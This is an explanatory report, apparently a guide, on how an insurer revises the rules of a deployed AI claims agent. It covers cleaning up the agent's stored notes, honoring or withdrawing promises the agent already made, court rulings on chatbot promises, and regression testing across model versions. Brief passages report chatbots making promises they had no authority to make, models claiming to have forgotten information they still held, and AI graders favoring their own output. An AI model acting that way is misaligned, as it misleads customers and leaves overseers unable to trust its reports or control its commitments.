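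The test memory should contain notes that the agent wrote itself, because a tester who writes tidy sample notes could easily miss failures caused by outdated experience. Xu and colleagues also tried histories they had written by hand. If such a history included a step in which the agent checked its result, the agent copied that step and succeeded in 88% of cases despite the outdated experience, compared with 46% when it used its own history.

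To check that the old rule is gone, the insurer has to inspect the agent's stored notes directly rather than ask the agent whether it has forgotten the rule. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that language models failed to delete information on request even when they claimed to have forgotten it.

### Why the agent can't be left to update its own notes

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) provides some evidence against announcing the new rule and letting the agent correct its memory as it goes, though this could save the insurer work. Patel tested a model on 78 questions about facts that changed over a series of conversations, such as where someone lives. In one condition, the model could see all the relevant conversations. In the other, it kept notes of up to 300 characters, rewrote them after each conversation and answered from the notes alone.

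OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with full context and 77% with its own notes. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini fell from 82% to 63%. When a model answered incorrectly from its notes, they had usually lost the relevant fact or still contained the old one. When asked where a woman called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her.

Patel then tested GPT-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions with much longer histories. Accuracy fell from 68% with about two conversations to 28% with about 48. Allowing 24 times as much space for notes didn't help, although a sample of 25 is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The extra conversations were distractions and didn't contain more updates to the fact. This suggests that an agent can lose track of a change just because many unrelated conversations follow it.

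Training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on artificial conversations in which facts changed improved its score slightly, from 7 correct answers out of 78 to 13. This was a single training run, and the insurer can't retrain its provider's model anyway.

*Supersede* tests facts, and norms could be easier or harder to update. Companies usually announce a revised norm clearly, whereas the changes in Patel's conversations were often implicit. When he used simple, explicit updates and left the full history in view, leading models answered every question correctly. But a norm may be scattered across procedures and examples that never state it, whereas a fact about Rachel has one current value. Customers also rarely ask which norm an agent is following, though they do ask directly where something is or what it costs. The study is a good reason not to rely on the agent to remove old norms from its memory,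 but its percentages don't predict how many notes reflecting those norms would remain.

### Revising stored procedures

A saved procedure usually contains useful steps as well as the outdated one. Deleting the burst-pipe checklist would remove the outdated offer of payment, but also the reminder to shut off the water. PolicyBank and ESCROW are systems for revising such procedures and checking the result.

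*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) stores a separate entry for each thing an agent can do with a tool. Each entry lists when it applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do. For the insurer, the entry on promising payments might apply whenever a customer asks about money. The agent would check whether a person has approved a payment, then either state the approved amount or explain that someone is reviewing the claim.

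Before an agent is deployed, a developer tests it and explains any mistakes. A second model reviews the agent's work and this feedback, then adds a memory entry, revises one, or makes no change. The researchers tested this method on simulated airline and retail customer service, using tasks in which the written policy differed from what the company wanted.

With the policy in its prompt and no memory, Gemini 3 Pro passed 1% of the airline tasks that tested these gaps. PolicyBank raised this to 74%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the exact clarification, closing 82% of the difference. The agent was less consistent with PolicyBank, passing the same task four times in a row in only 48% of cases, compared with 87% with the human clarification. When the feedback showed only whether the agent had passed or failed, without an explanation, the success rate was 31%.

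A correction to an agent's memory can be too broad and need a second correction. The written airline policy allowed refunds under travel insurance for health or weather reasons. After feedback that other unforeseen reasons should count, the memory became so broad that the agent allowed an ineligible voluntary cancellation. A later correction distinguished unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. If the insurer used PolicyBank, it would want to find such errors in tests, before the agent made promises to customers.

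PolicyBank's tests involved gaps in a policy, whereas the insurer is replacing a policy that was worded as intended. The insurer also knows the new rule, so it doesn't need a model to infer the rule from mistakes. The structured entries could still help the insurer find the tools and procedures the rule affects.

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system developed at BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank. The bank's agent audits documents submitted with mortgage applications, using written procedures called skills. Each skill is linked to the policy clause it came from, so when a clause changes, the link shows which skills may need revision. ESCROW also compares the amended policy with the skills and creates test cases for anything in the policy that the skills don't cover.

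Several copies of a language model then examine failures and propose changes, and another step combines the proposals that enough of them agree on. ESCROW accepts a revised set of skills only if every category of case stays close to its original pass rate:

new pass rate ≥ (1 − 0.05) × original pass rate

A category that started at 80% must stay at or above 76%, even if the overall average improves. ESCROW also retests a sample of cases that earlier revisions fixed. Each change appears as a comparison of old and new text that a compliance officer can review.

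ESCROW scored 80% on 210 cases it hadn't used for its revisions, compared with 71% for an earlier method called AutoSkill and 60% for skills edited by human experts. The agent had up to three attempts at each case and passed if any one succeeded. That is a generous measure for an insurer, because a correct answer on the third attempt doesn't help a customer who received an unauthorized promise on the first.

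The researchers also replayed four consecutive 15-day periods of feedback. Over four rounds of revision, the pass rate on past cases fell from 86% to 70% without the retests but stayed near 84% with them. The researchers don't report a separate test of amended policies, so it is unclear how well ESCROW handles a change like the insurer's.

A change of norm also makes some of the expected answers in the retests out of date. The insurer's past cases would include claims in which promising a payment immediately was the right answer, so ESCROW would count the revised behavior as a failure. The insurer would have to correct those answers before using the cases to judge a new procedure.

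### Deletion, audit and what customers want kept

Deleting notes written under the old norms prevents the agent from retrieving those copies, but it also destroys evidence. If a customer complains on day 70 about a promise from day 10, an auditor will want to see the rule and notes the agent was using. The insurer may also need the originals if it later discovers that a rewrite changed an amount or dropped a customer's preference.

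Keeping the notes in the same memory with a label is risky unless the software reliably filters them out. A safer compromise is to move them to an archive the agent can't search. The archive should record when the insurer withdrew each note and why. If policy allows the operator to keep source histories at all, Goyal and Ray recommend encrypting them, limiting access to them and scheduling their deletion.

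Deleting everything derived from an old note would often remove too much. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) studied agents that write summaries partly from earlier summaries. A typical summary drew on more than a hundred conversation turns, so forgetting 1% of the turns would erase 74.8% of the derived memories. If the insurer deleted every summary that had used one of its old-norm notes, it could lose most of what the agent knew about its customers. It should instead rebuild those summaries from the corrected notes.

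Most customers would probably prefer this too. Someone who has already explained their disability or described their damaged kitchen shouldn't have to do it again because the insurer changed a payment rule. The agent can usually keep a preference in modified form. For example, the note that a customer wants to know right away what she will get could become "Keep her informed promptly, but don't promise an amount without approval."

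If a customer asks the insurer to forget something, an archive designed for auditors could still preserve the details the customer wants removed. Before it creates the archive, the insurer should find out which records the law requires it to keep and which it must erase. It can reduce the conflict by archiving the rule and the decision without unnecessary personal details, such as the ages of the customer's children.

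### The 24 notes that remain

Suppose 240 of the insurer's 6,000 notes contain the old norm and its search finds 90% of them. The insurer corrects those 216 notes and misses the other 24.

The old-norm notes that remain could still affect many claims. If each claim drew ten notes at random, about a third of claims would have received at least one old-norm note before the cleanup, and about 4% (16 out of 400) would afterwards. The real figure could be higher, because an agent handling a payment is more likely to retrieve notes about payments than unrelated notes.

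The insurer also has to estimate the 90%, since it can't count notes it hasn't found. It could have employees read a random sample of 500 notes. About 20 should carry the old norm, and if the search had found 18 of those, its estimated success rate would be 90%. But with only 20 such notes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even if the total of 240 were correct, between about 3 and 76 notes could remain.

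A second search that also found 90% would reduce the 24 missed notes to two or three if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. More would probably remain, because both searches would tend to miss vague notes such as "Put her mind at ease about the money." Employees reading all 6,000 notes by hand would find more, but they would miss some too.

The insurer therefore still needs a check outside memory. The payment service can't stop the agent from making a promise, so staff or a tested filter should keep reviewing messages about money after the cleanup. If they catch an unauthorized promise, the insurer should examine the notes the agent retrieved, which may include one of the missing 24.

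The number of old-norm notes can also grow again. Claims that finish under the old norm will keep adding notes until day 56, and a new summary may copy an old-norm note that the search missed. The insurer should label these notes as they appear and repeat the whole search after the last of those claims ends.

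## Honoring or withdrawing promises and approvals given earlier

On day 14, the agent has promised money to 30 customers who are still waiting for it. The insurer can correct the prompt, block the payments and archive the agent's notes, but the customers still have the agent's messages. The insurer also has to decide whether to pay them.

A commitment is a promise or agreement that an agent has made, or a permission that someone has given it, on which someone may rely. A claims agent accumulates four kinds:

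| Kind | Example from a claim | Who may lose if the insurer withdraws it | Starting point on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to a user | "We'll pay you $300 by Friday." | The customer | Keep it, unless the revised norm rules out the payment itself |
| Agreement with a third party | A plumber booked for day 16 | The plumber, and the customer with the leak | Keep it, or cancel on the agreed terms |
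| Approval received from a person | A supervisor's yes to a repair bill on day 9 | Usually nobody, until the agent acts on it or tells someone | Check what the supervisor approved |
| Authority delegated to the agent | Permission to promise small payments | Nobody outside the insurer | It ends for claims under the revised norm |

The insurer can end delegated authority on a chosen date because that authority concerns only what the agent does next. Promises that the agent made while it had the authority are owed to other people, so they need individual attention. Five questions help, in this order:

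1. Who is bound, and to whom?
2. Did the agent have authority to make the commitment at the time?
3. Does the revised norm forbid keeping it, or only making new ones like it?
4. Who has relied on it, and what would they lose?
5. If the insurer can't keep it as it stands, what can it offer instead?

An insurer that started with the last question would end up bargaining over promises it could simply keep.

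### Who owes the payment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, proposed a compact way to write commitments down:

c = C(x, y, G, p)

The debtor x is committed to the creditor y to bring about p. The context group G sets the norms that apply to the commitment and settles disputes about it. Later work, including *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, replaces p with a condition and a result, so the debtor owes the result only if the condition holds. Suppose the insurer's agent wrote, "Send me the plumber's invoice and we'll pay you $300." The insurer is the debtor, the customer is the creditor, sending the invoice is the condition and the payment is the result. The context group might be the country's insurance market, with its laws and complaints body.

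The insurer owes the $300, and neither the agent nor the model owes anything. In Singh's account, an organization can hold commitments and remains the same debtor when its members change, so the insurer still owes the money after the provider retires the model on day 60. Singh's *Commitments for MAS* separates social commitments, which one party owes another, from psychological commitments, which are internal to an agent. A replacement model may have no trace of the old model's plan to pay, but that affects only the psychological commitment.

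A commitment can also exist before the creditor hears of it. In Singh's example, he is committed as soon as he mails a letter offering a student a research assistantship. An offer that the insurer's agent mailed on day 13 therefore counts as made before the switch, even if it arrived on day 15.

Singh lists six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
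| Create | Starts the commitment | The debtor | The agent promises $300 on the insurer's behalf |
| Discharge | Satisfies it | The debtor, by bringing about the result | The insurer pays |
| Cancel | Revokes it | The debtor, within the group's rules | The insurer withdraws the offer |
| Release | Frees the debtor, without counting as success or failure | The creditor or the context group | The customer accepts another arrangement |
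| Delegate | Gives the duty to a new debtor | The new debtor or the context group | A repair firm takes over the job |
| Assign | Gives the benefit to a new creditor | The creditor, if authorized, or the context group | The customer asks the insurer to pay the plumber directly |

In the version of delegation that Singh (2019) teaches in *Service-Oriented Computing*, the original debtor, here the insurer, remains ultimately responsible. If the repair firm never turns up, the customer can come back to the insurer.

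The most useful distinction here is between canceling a promise, which the insurer can do by itself, and releasing the insurer from it, which only the customer or the context group can do. A letter from the insurer saying "your earlier offer no longer applies" is a cancellation, even if it is politely worded.

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* distinguishes between canceling a commitment before its condition is met, which terminates it, and canceling it afterwards, which violates it. A customer who has already sent the plumber's invoice has done everything the agent asked. The insurer should therefore find out which of the 30 customers have met their conditions before it contacts any of them about changes.

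Singh also argues that the terms for revoking a commitment matter as much as those for satisfying it. A group's policy might forbid cancellation, allow it at will, or allow it only if something else happens first. The insurer's agent probably never mentioned revocation when it promised $300 by Friday. Future offers could state when they lapse, which would make the next revision easier.

### Whether the agent had authority

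An agent has actual authority to do only what its operator has permitted. The insurer should judge each promise by the norm that governed the claim when the agent made the promise. If tasks are pinned, the records help the insurer do this. Van Dongen and Guardiani point out that each trace then belongs to one version of the agent and shows which prompt, tools and model settings were active.

An agent has apparent authority to do what the operator's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe it may do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose chatbot had no authority to offer discounts but gave a customer a code for 80% off. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and canceled the order, so no court had to decide whether a customer may trust what an official service channel offers.

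British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered a similar problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares that day. The chatbot replied that someone who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on November 17. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

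Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there. It found negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada also invoked the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy.

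The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what it calculated Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two $10 errors in addition, and its own figures would give damages of $670.88.)

Air Canada's rule against late claims was already on its website when the chatbot misstated it. Most of the insurer's promises, by contrast, were accurate when the agent made them, and the rule changed later. If the insurer withdrew a promise on day 14, the customer would struggle to show that the original message was misleading and would probably have to argue from contract law instead. But the tribunal's reasoning about responsibility still applies, so the insurer shouldn't expect blaming its agent to work as a defense.

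Courts have since reached different results on different facts. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a chatbot that had falsely described the two managing directors of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, as medical specialists. Härting, a German law firm, says the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court also rejected the defense that a chatbot is a third party. The case was about misleading advertising, so nobody was asking the court to enforce a promise. As of June, the judgment was not final because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

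In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a promise made by a general-purpose chatbot. A user had asked about a university, and the chatbot gave a false campus address. When the user objected, it promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. City News Service reports that the user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. Neither side appealed. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court doesn't regard AI as a legal subject, so the chatbot's statement didn't express the provider's intention or bind the provider.

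This ruling would help the insurer little with most of its promises. The provider in Hangzhou offered a general tool and had never decided to compensate people for wrong addresses. But the insurer put its agent in charge of claims and expressly allowed it to promise small payments, so the insurer itself intended to pay.

As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no comparable decision in the United States. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

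Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that an unauthorized statement that doesn't change a contract may still mislead a customer, or oblige the company to investigate and correct the error. How far a customer may reasonably rely on a chatbot depends partly on how the company presents it. The insurer's agent knows the customer's name, has the claim file and answers under the insurer's brand, so customers have more reason to believe it than to believe a chatbot that only gives office hours.

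### Ending a norm or undoing its effects

Lawyers distinguish two ways to remove a norm. Abrogation ends a norm from now on and usually leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment treats the norm as if it had never been valid, so it also cancels the norm's past effects. Governatori and Rotolo tried to express both in formal logic in *Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part paper from 2008.

The insurer's revision is an abrogation. The agent's permission to promise small payments ends on day 14, but the promises it made under that permission still stand. Annulment might be appropriate if the insurer learned that the old norm had been unlawful from the start. The insurer would then have to question even the payments it made on day 5, and perhaps ask customers to return them.

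Abrogation can still block some past effects. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a 2006 norm classes anyone with an income under 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. If it abrogates the old definition retroactively, lawyers may argue that someone with an income of 4,000 euros should keep the house. But the label "needy" can't carry over into 2007, because that person would then get medical aid meant only for people under the new threshold.

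The agent's old "payment approved" entries are the insurer's equivalent of that label. The customers can keep their $300, but from day 14 those entries must not count as a person's approval.

Governatori and Rotolo also show why an operator should be careful when it undoes a norm's effects. They model a legal system as a series of versions. After an abrogation, a conclusion from an earlier version can persist even though the rule behind it has ended. An annulment has to trace everything that depended on the rule. Their example has four rules:

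a ⇒ b  
b, c ⇒ d  
d ⇒ e  
f ⇒ e

Suppose an insurer's agent promises a customer $300 for emergency plumbing, and the customer accepts. If someone annuls the rule that led to the promise, neither the promise nor the resulting agreement holds. But if the customer's policy covers $300 of emergency plumbing anyway, the insurer still owes the money. The insurer should therefore read the policy before it withdraws anything.

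A Toronto car dealer ended up doing something close to an abrogation. In June 2026, Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* retold a CBC report about Zack Giacomelli, who had asked BMW Toronto to buy back his car. "Quinn", which he took for a salesperson, offered him $27,162.79, the amount left on his loan. A human employee then called to say that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made a mistake, and that the real offer was $20,000. After CBC contacted the dealer, it honored the original figure and announced that only human employees would present such offers in future, a rule much like the insurer's revised norm. The dealer said the chatbot had never had permission to negotiate by itself, so the promise it kept had a weaker claim to being honored than most of the insurer's 30.

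### When a revised norm should override a promise

One reason to honor a promise is that the customer may already have relied on it. A customer who expects $300 on Friday may hire a plumber on Wednesday. Honoring promises also preserves trust, since an agent's offers are of little use if they lapse whenever the company rewrites its rules. It is also fair. The insurer chose to let the agent make promises and saved staff time by doing so, while the customer had no say in the norm and no way to know it would change.

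These reasons have limits. Some customers rely on a promise more than others, and someone who has spent nothing and changed no plans loses less than someone who has hired a plumber. The insurer can often make up the loss with money instead of doing exactly what the agent said. Trust also depends on more than keeping promises, since customers would hardly trust an insurer that did something harmful because its software had offered to.

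But the insurer may have revised the norm because the old one was harmful, in which case every promise it keeps would repeat the harm. Also, if customers learned on day 0 that quick offers would stop on day 14, some might press the agent for one before then.

The insurer has much less reason to worry about harm once it separates making a promise from keeping it. It objected to the old norm because nobody checked the agent's offers. Even if the agent has already made an offer, a person can check the payment before it goes out. The objection still applies only when the payment itself would do damage.

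The insurer can take steps in advance to limit the collecting of promises. It could lower the amount the agent may offer during the notice period, or announce the change to customers only when it takes effect. It could also compare daily offers before and after day 0 and examine any sudden rise. But a customer who asked for something the old norm allowed has done nothing wrong, and the insurer was willing to pay the same amount a day earlier. Small limits keep the cost of such requests low.

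If an insurer's AI agent promised a customer $300 toward replacing a soaked carpet that the policy covers, the insurer should pay. Paying harms nobody, the customer may already have ordered the carpet, and a brief review satisfies the revised norm.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent promised a customer that it would cover the rental of a gasoline-powered pump for a closed basement, where the exhaust could poison the family. The insurer shouldn't keep this promise, however much the customer relied on it. Someone should call the customer at once, tell them not to run the pump, and arrange an electric one. Because the customer relied on the promise, the insurer should still refund any rental fee they have already paid.

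### Why an old approval may not cover the same act

An approval covers only what the approver was asked. On day 9, the agent asked a supervisor whether $280 was a fair price for mending a pipe, and she said yes. Suppose that on day 14 the insurer introduces a norm that whoever approves a payment must also confirm that the policy covers the loss and that the bank details are correct. The plumber, the repair and the price are the same, but nobody has checked the coverage or the bank details. If the agent treats the supervisor's earlier answer as the approval it now needs, the payment will go out without the checks that were the reason for the norm.

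The supervisor may also have relied on other safeguards. She might have agreed quickly because the finance department reviewed every payment at the end of the week. If the revision drops that review, her approval becomes the last check, which she never meant it to be.

Late answers cause a different problem. In the setup van Dongen and Guardiani describe, an approval that arrives a month after the request restarts the version of the agent that asked for it. Suppose the agent sends a request on day 12 and the supervisor clicks "approve" on day 20. She may be thinking of the revised policy, but the form still has the old question. The insurer should withdraw unanswered requests on day 14 and send new ones.

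To decide whether an old approval still counts, the insurer needs a record of the exact action and amount, the information the approver saw, the policy version and any expiry date. It can reuse the approval if the person would be entitled to give it under the revised norm, checked everything the norm requires, and nothing important has changed since. Otherwise it should ask only for the missing part. For example, if only the bank details remain to be checked, the supervisor doesn't need to judge the price of the pipe again.

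When a revision loosens a rule, earlier refusals deserve the same attention as earlier promises and approvals. If a supervisor refused a payment for a reason that no longer applies under the revised norm, the customer shouldn't have to discover the change and apply again.

Withdrawing an approval is usually easy while it stays inside the company. But once the agent has told the plumber, "Your $280 is approved," he may buy parts. The insurer then has a commitment to a third party and should treat it as one, whatever it decides about the supervisor's original answer.

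### Sorting the insurer's 30 promises

| Promises | What the insurer finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Within the old limits, and safe to pay | Pays after a person signs them off |
| 5 | Authorized, but unsuitable as worded | Offers new terms and covers costs already incurred |
| 3 | Outside the agent's authority from the start | Corrects them promptly and assesses each customer's loss |

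The agent had the authority to make the 22 promises, and the revised norm doesn't forbid the payments. It is too late for a person to approve the promises in advance, as the revised norm would require, but a person can still approve the payments. The reviewer should confirm that each promise was within the old limits, that the customer has met any conditions, and that the payment is going to the right account. The reviewer should not ask whether the insurer would make the same offer today, because that would apply the revised norm to a decision the insurer claims to be honoring.

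The review also has to be fast so that promised payments go out on time. At 15 minutes each, the 22 checks take five and a half hours, so one employee could finish them on day 14. If the average promise is $300, the payments total $6,600, which the insurer would have paid anyway if it had not changed the norm.

In three of the five promises that need new terms, the agent told a customer, "Send me each repair bill and I'll pay it." To keep such a promise, the agent would have to decide on new payments for weeks, and the revised norm reserves those decisions for a person. The insurer can pay the bills for work the customer has already ordered, then offer to respond to each later bill within a working day. The fourth is the promise to pay for the gasoline pump. In the fifth, the agent agreed to pay into an account whose details arrived in an unverified email. The customer should get the full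 amount, but only after someone has called a known number to confirm the account.

In Singh's terms, the insurer is asking these five customers to release it from one commitment and accept another, and they may refuse. If a customer insists on the original promise, the insurer can still refuse to pay for a dangerous pump or send money to a doubtful account, but it should record that it broke its promise, refund what the customer spent relying on the promise, and explain how to complain.

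The agent had no authority to make the last three promises even on day 13, so they are unrelated to the change of norm. It promised one customer a whole new kitchen, waived another's deductible, and offered a payment to someone whose policy had lapsed. The insurer found these promises only because the revision prompted it to check.

The insurer may still owe customers something even if the promises were unauthorized. Air Canada's chatbot had no authority to change the rules on bereavement fares, but the airline still had to pay. An employee should call each customer that day, before they spend more money they won't receive. The employee should explain the mistake, check what the policy covers regardless of the promise, and ask what the customer has already bought or signed. The kitchen customer may be entitled to a repair. The customer whose policy lapsed may have hired a plumber because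 of the agent's message, and the insurer should reimburse that bill if relying on the message was reasonable. The insurer should also take legal advice before refusing to pay the rest, because what it owes may depend on where the customer lives.

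## Testing the new behavior before and after the switch

By day 14, the insurer needs evidence that its agent waits for a person's approval before promising money and still handles the rest of a claim as well as before. The insurer can gather this evidence in six steps, the last two of which involve real customers.

| Step | What the insurer does | What the step can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write cases where the norms disagree | Has a customer with a flooded kitchen ask for $300 | Damage to unrelated behavior |
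| 2. Add cases where nothing should change | Has a customer ask how to shut off the water | Situations nobody thought of |
| 3. Run both versions on the same cases | Compares the answers case by case | The effect of long, messy histories |
| 4. Replay saved open tasks | Lets the new version continue copies of the 400 open claims | How customers respond |
| 5. Try a small share of traffic | Gives the new version 40 real claims | Rare failures, and the later stages of a claim |
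| 6. Monitor | Keeps checking real claims after the switch | Harm done before anyone notices |

The insurer needs to test the revised norm on both the replacement model and the old one. New claims will use the replacement model, but open claims that switch to the revised norm will stay on the old model. Testing only the replacement model would not show how the old model handles those open claims under the revised norm.

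### Writing the cases

In the flooded-kitchen case, the agent should now say that a colleague will review the request. The insurer also needs to test less obvious cases. One customer might ask whether to order a new carpet, and a simple "yes" would imply that the insurer will pay for it. A supervisor might already have approved $280 for another customer, and the agent should then state the amount without delay.

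An agent that refused to discuss money at all would pass many of these cases. The insurer therefore also needs cases where the agent's behavior should stay the same, such as explaining a deductible or holding back a payment because an invoice looks forged. Two employees should separately write the right answer to each case. If they disagree, the norm is probably unclear, and the insurer should fix the norm's wording before testing.

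Past failures are another good source of test cases. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and turned the failures into tests. Better results on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. OpenAI also advises matching the length of tests to the length of real tasks, so some of the insurer's cases should contain weeks of history.

If an employee keeps adjusting the prompt until it passes the test, the final score will be too high. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had a model repeatedly revise prompts for tasks in law, mathematics and other fields. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used to choose the prompts, but by only 5.2 points on examples kept aside. The insurer should hide some of its test cases from whoever writes the prompt.

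### How an average can hide new failures

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) described this problem before chatbots were common. It gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will have to return to the hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its overall accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she continues to trust its predictions for them.

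Bansal and colleagues measure such changes with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. In one experiment, the researchers trained a simple model on 200 examples to predict deaths in the hospital, then trained another on 5,000. A standard measure of predictive performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning the second model was wrong in 60% of the cases the first had got right.

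In another experiment, paid workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of errors, the workers did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI.

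Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They call it a "negative flip" when the new model gets a case wrong that the old one got right. They also count changes from one wrong answer to another, since a user may have learned to work around the old mistake. They reduced negative flips by up to 40% by training an adapter to draw on the old model where the new one made errors. The insurer can't do this, so it has to find the flips and deal with them in other ways.

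Recent commercial models have the same problem. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions and ran each question 50 times on each model. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three sets of questions:

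| Questions | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Difficult mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

Although this upgrade improved the averages, an operator whose work resembled the 8.3% of instructions that GPT-5.5 followed less reliably would have gotten worse results.

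A revised prompt can change many answers while barely changing the total score. On a set of 49 legal questions, Mitra and Mahmud's revised prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so the score fell by only one question.

Some changes between two runs are random, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows a method from clinical psychology, where researchers compare a patient's change with the measurement error before calling it real. Xu and Wu cite a study of small open models in which testing each item once missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. The insurer should run each case several times. If an agent makes no unapproved promises in ten runs before the switch and five in ten runs after it, it has clearly become worse, but a single run could easily miss this.

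If a team could predict the flips, it could send only those cases to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this approach with small open models. The new model's confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions, but other signals often helped more with difficult mathematics and code. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model repaired some failures but also lost correct answers from the new model. One of the paper's three examples showed a clear net gain. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial providers don't offer.

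The insurer can use the compatibility score, but it should judge both versions by the revised norm, since some answers that were right under the old norm are now out of date.

### When the text changes as well as the model

OpenAI scores models from different years against the same text of its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 specific points in the spec. Each comes with a note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7.

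| Model | Compliance with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-4o scores 17 points lower than GPT-5 Thinking partly because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which loses points for breaking rules it never learned. Guo and Wolfe say they expect some increase for this reason, although they also see genuine improvement. They don't say how much of the difference comes from the changed Spec and how much from better training.

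An operator can separate the two effects by scoring each version against both the old norm and the revised one. Suppose the insurer's old version complied with the old norm in 96% of cases but would comply with the revised norm in only 90%. If the new version complies with the revised norm in 96%, the insurer has gained the six percentage points it wanted. But the new version follows its norm no more reliably than the old version followed its own, so the insurer shouldn't expect it to follow the next revision more reliably.

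Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test conversations aren't weighted by how important or common the situations are. The conversations are also short and text-only, so a model that scores 89% on them may do better or worse on a six-week claim.

### When the grader makes different mistakes on each version

The insurer might also want a model to grade its agent's answers, since reading hundreds of conversations takes time. If the grader makes the same kinds of errors on both versions, the comparison is still useful. Suppose the grader catches 80% of unapproved promises and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable messages. If the true rate of violations falls from 10% to 4%, the measured rate will fall from 12.5% to 8%, which understates the improvement but shows the right direction.

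But the new version's different wording can change how often the grader is wrong. It may often write, "A colleague will confirm your payment." If the grader incorrectly classifies this as a promise and wrongly flags 12% of the new version's acceptable messages, the reported violation rate will be 14.7%. The insurer would conclude that the agent had got worse, even though violations had fallen by more than half.

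Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found this problem when comparing AI graders' verdicts with software test results on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions. In eight comparisons, a grader's verdicts indicated an upgrade that the tests couldn't establish. In a separate test with two customer-service agents, one grader reversed a nine-point difference because it penalized a procedural habit that had no effect on the official result.

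Correcting the grader with data from the old version increased the error in the comparison, from 3.8 to 19.5 points on the coding tasks. Li recommends checking a sample of current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. With 80 such tasks, adding the grader's verdicts narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 5%, so the grader saved little human work.

In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest-scoring model. Li lists favoring their own output as a known bias of AI graders. This bias may or may not have affected OpenAI's results, but it is a reason for the insurer not to let its replacement model grade itself.

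### A prompt change that sent bills to the wrong team

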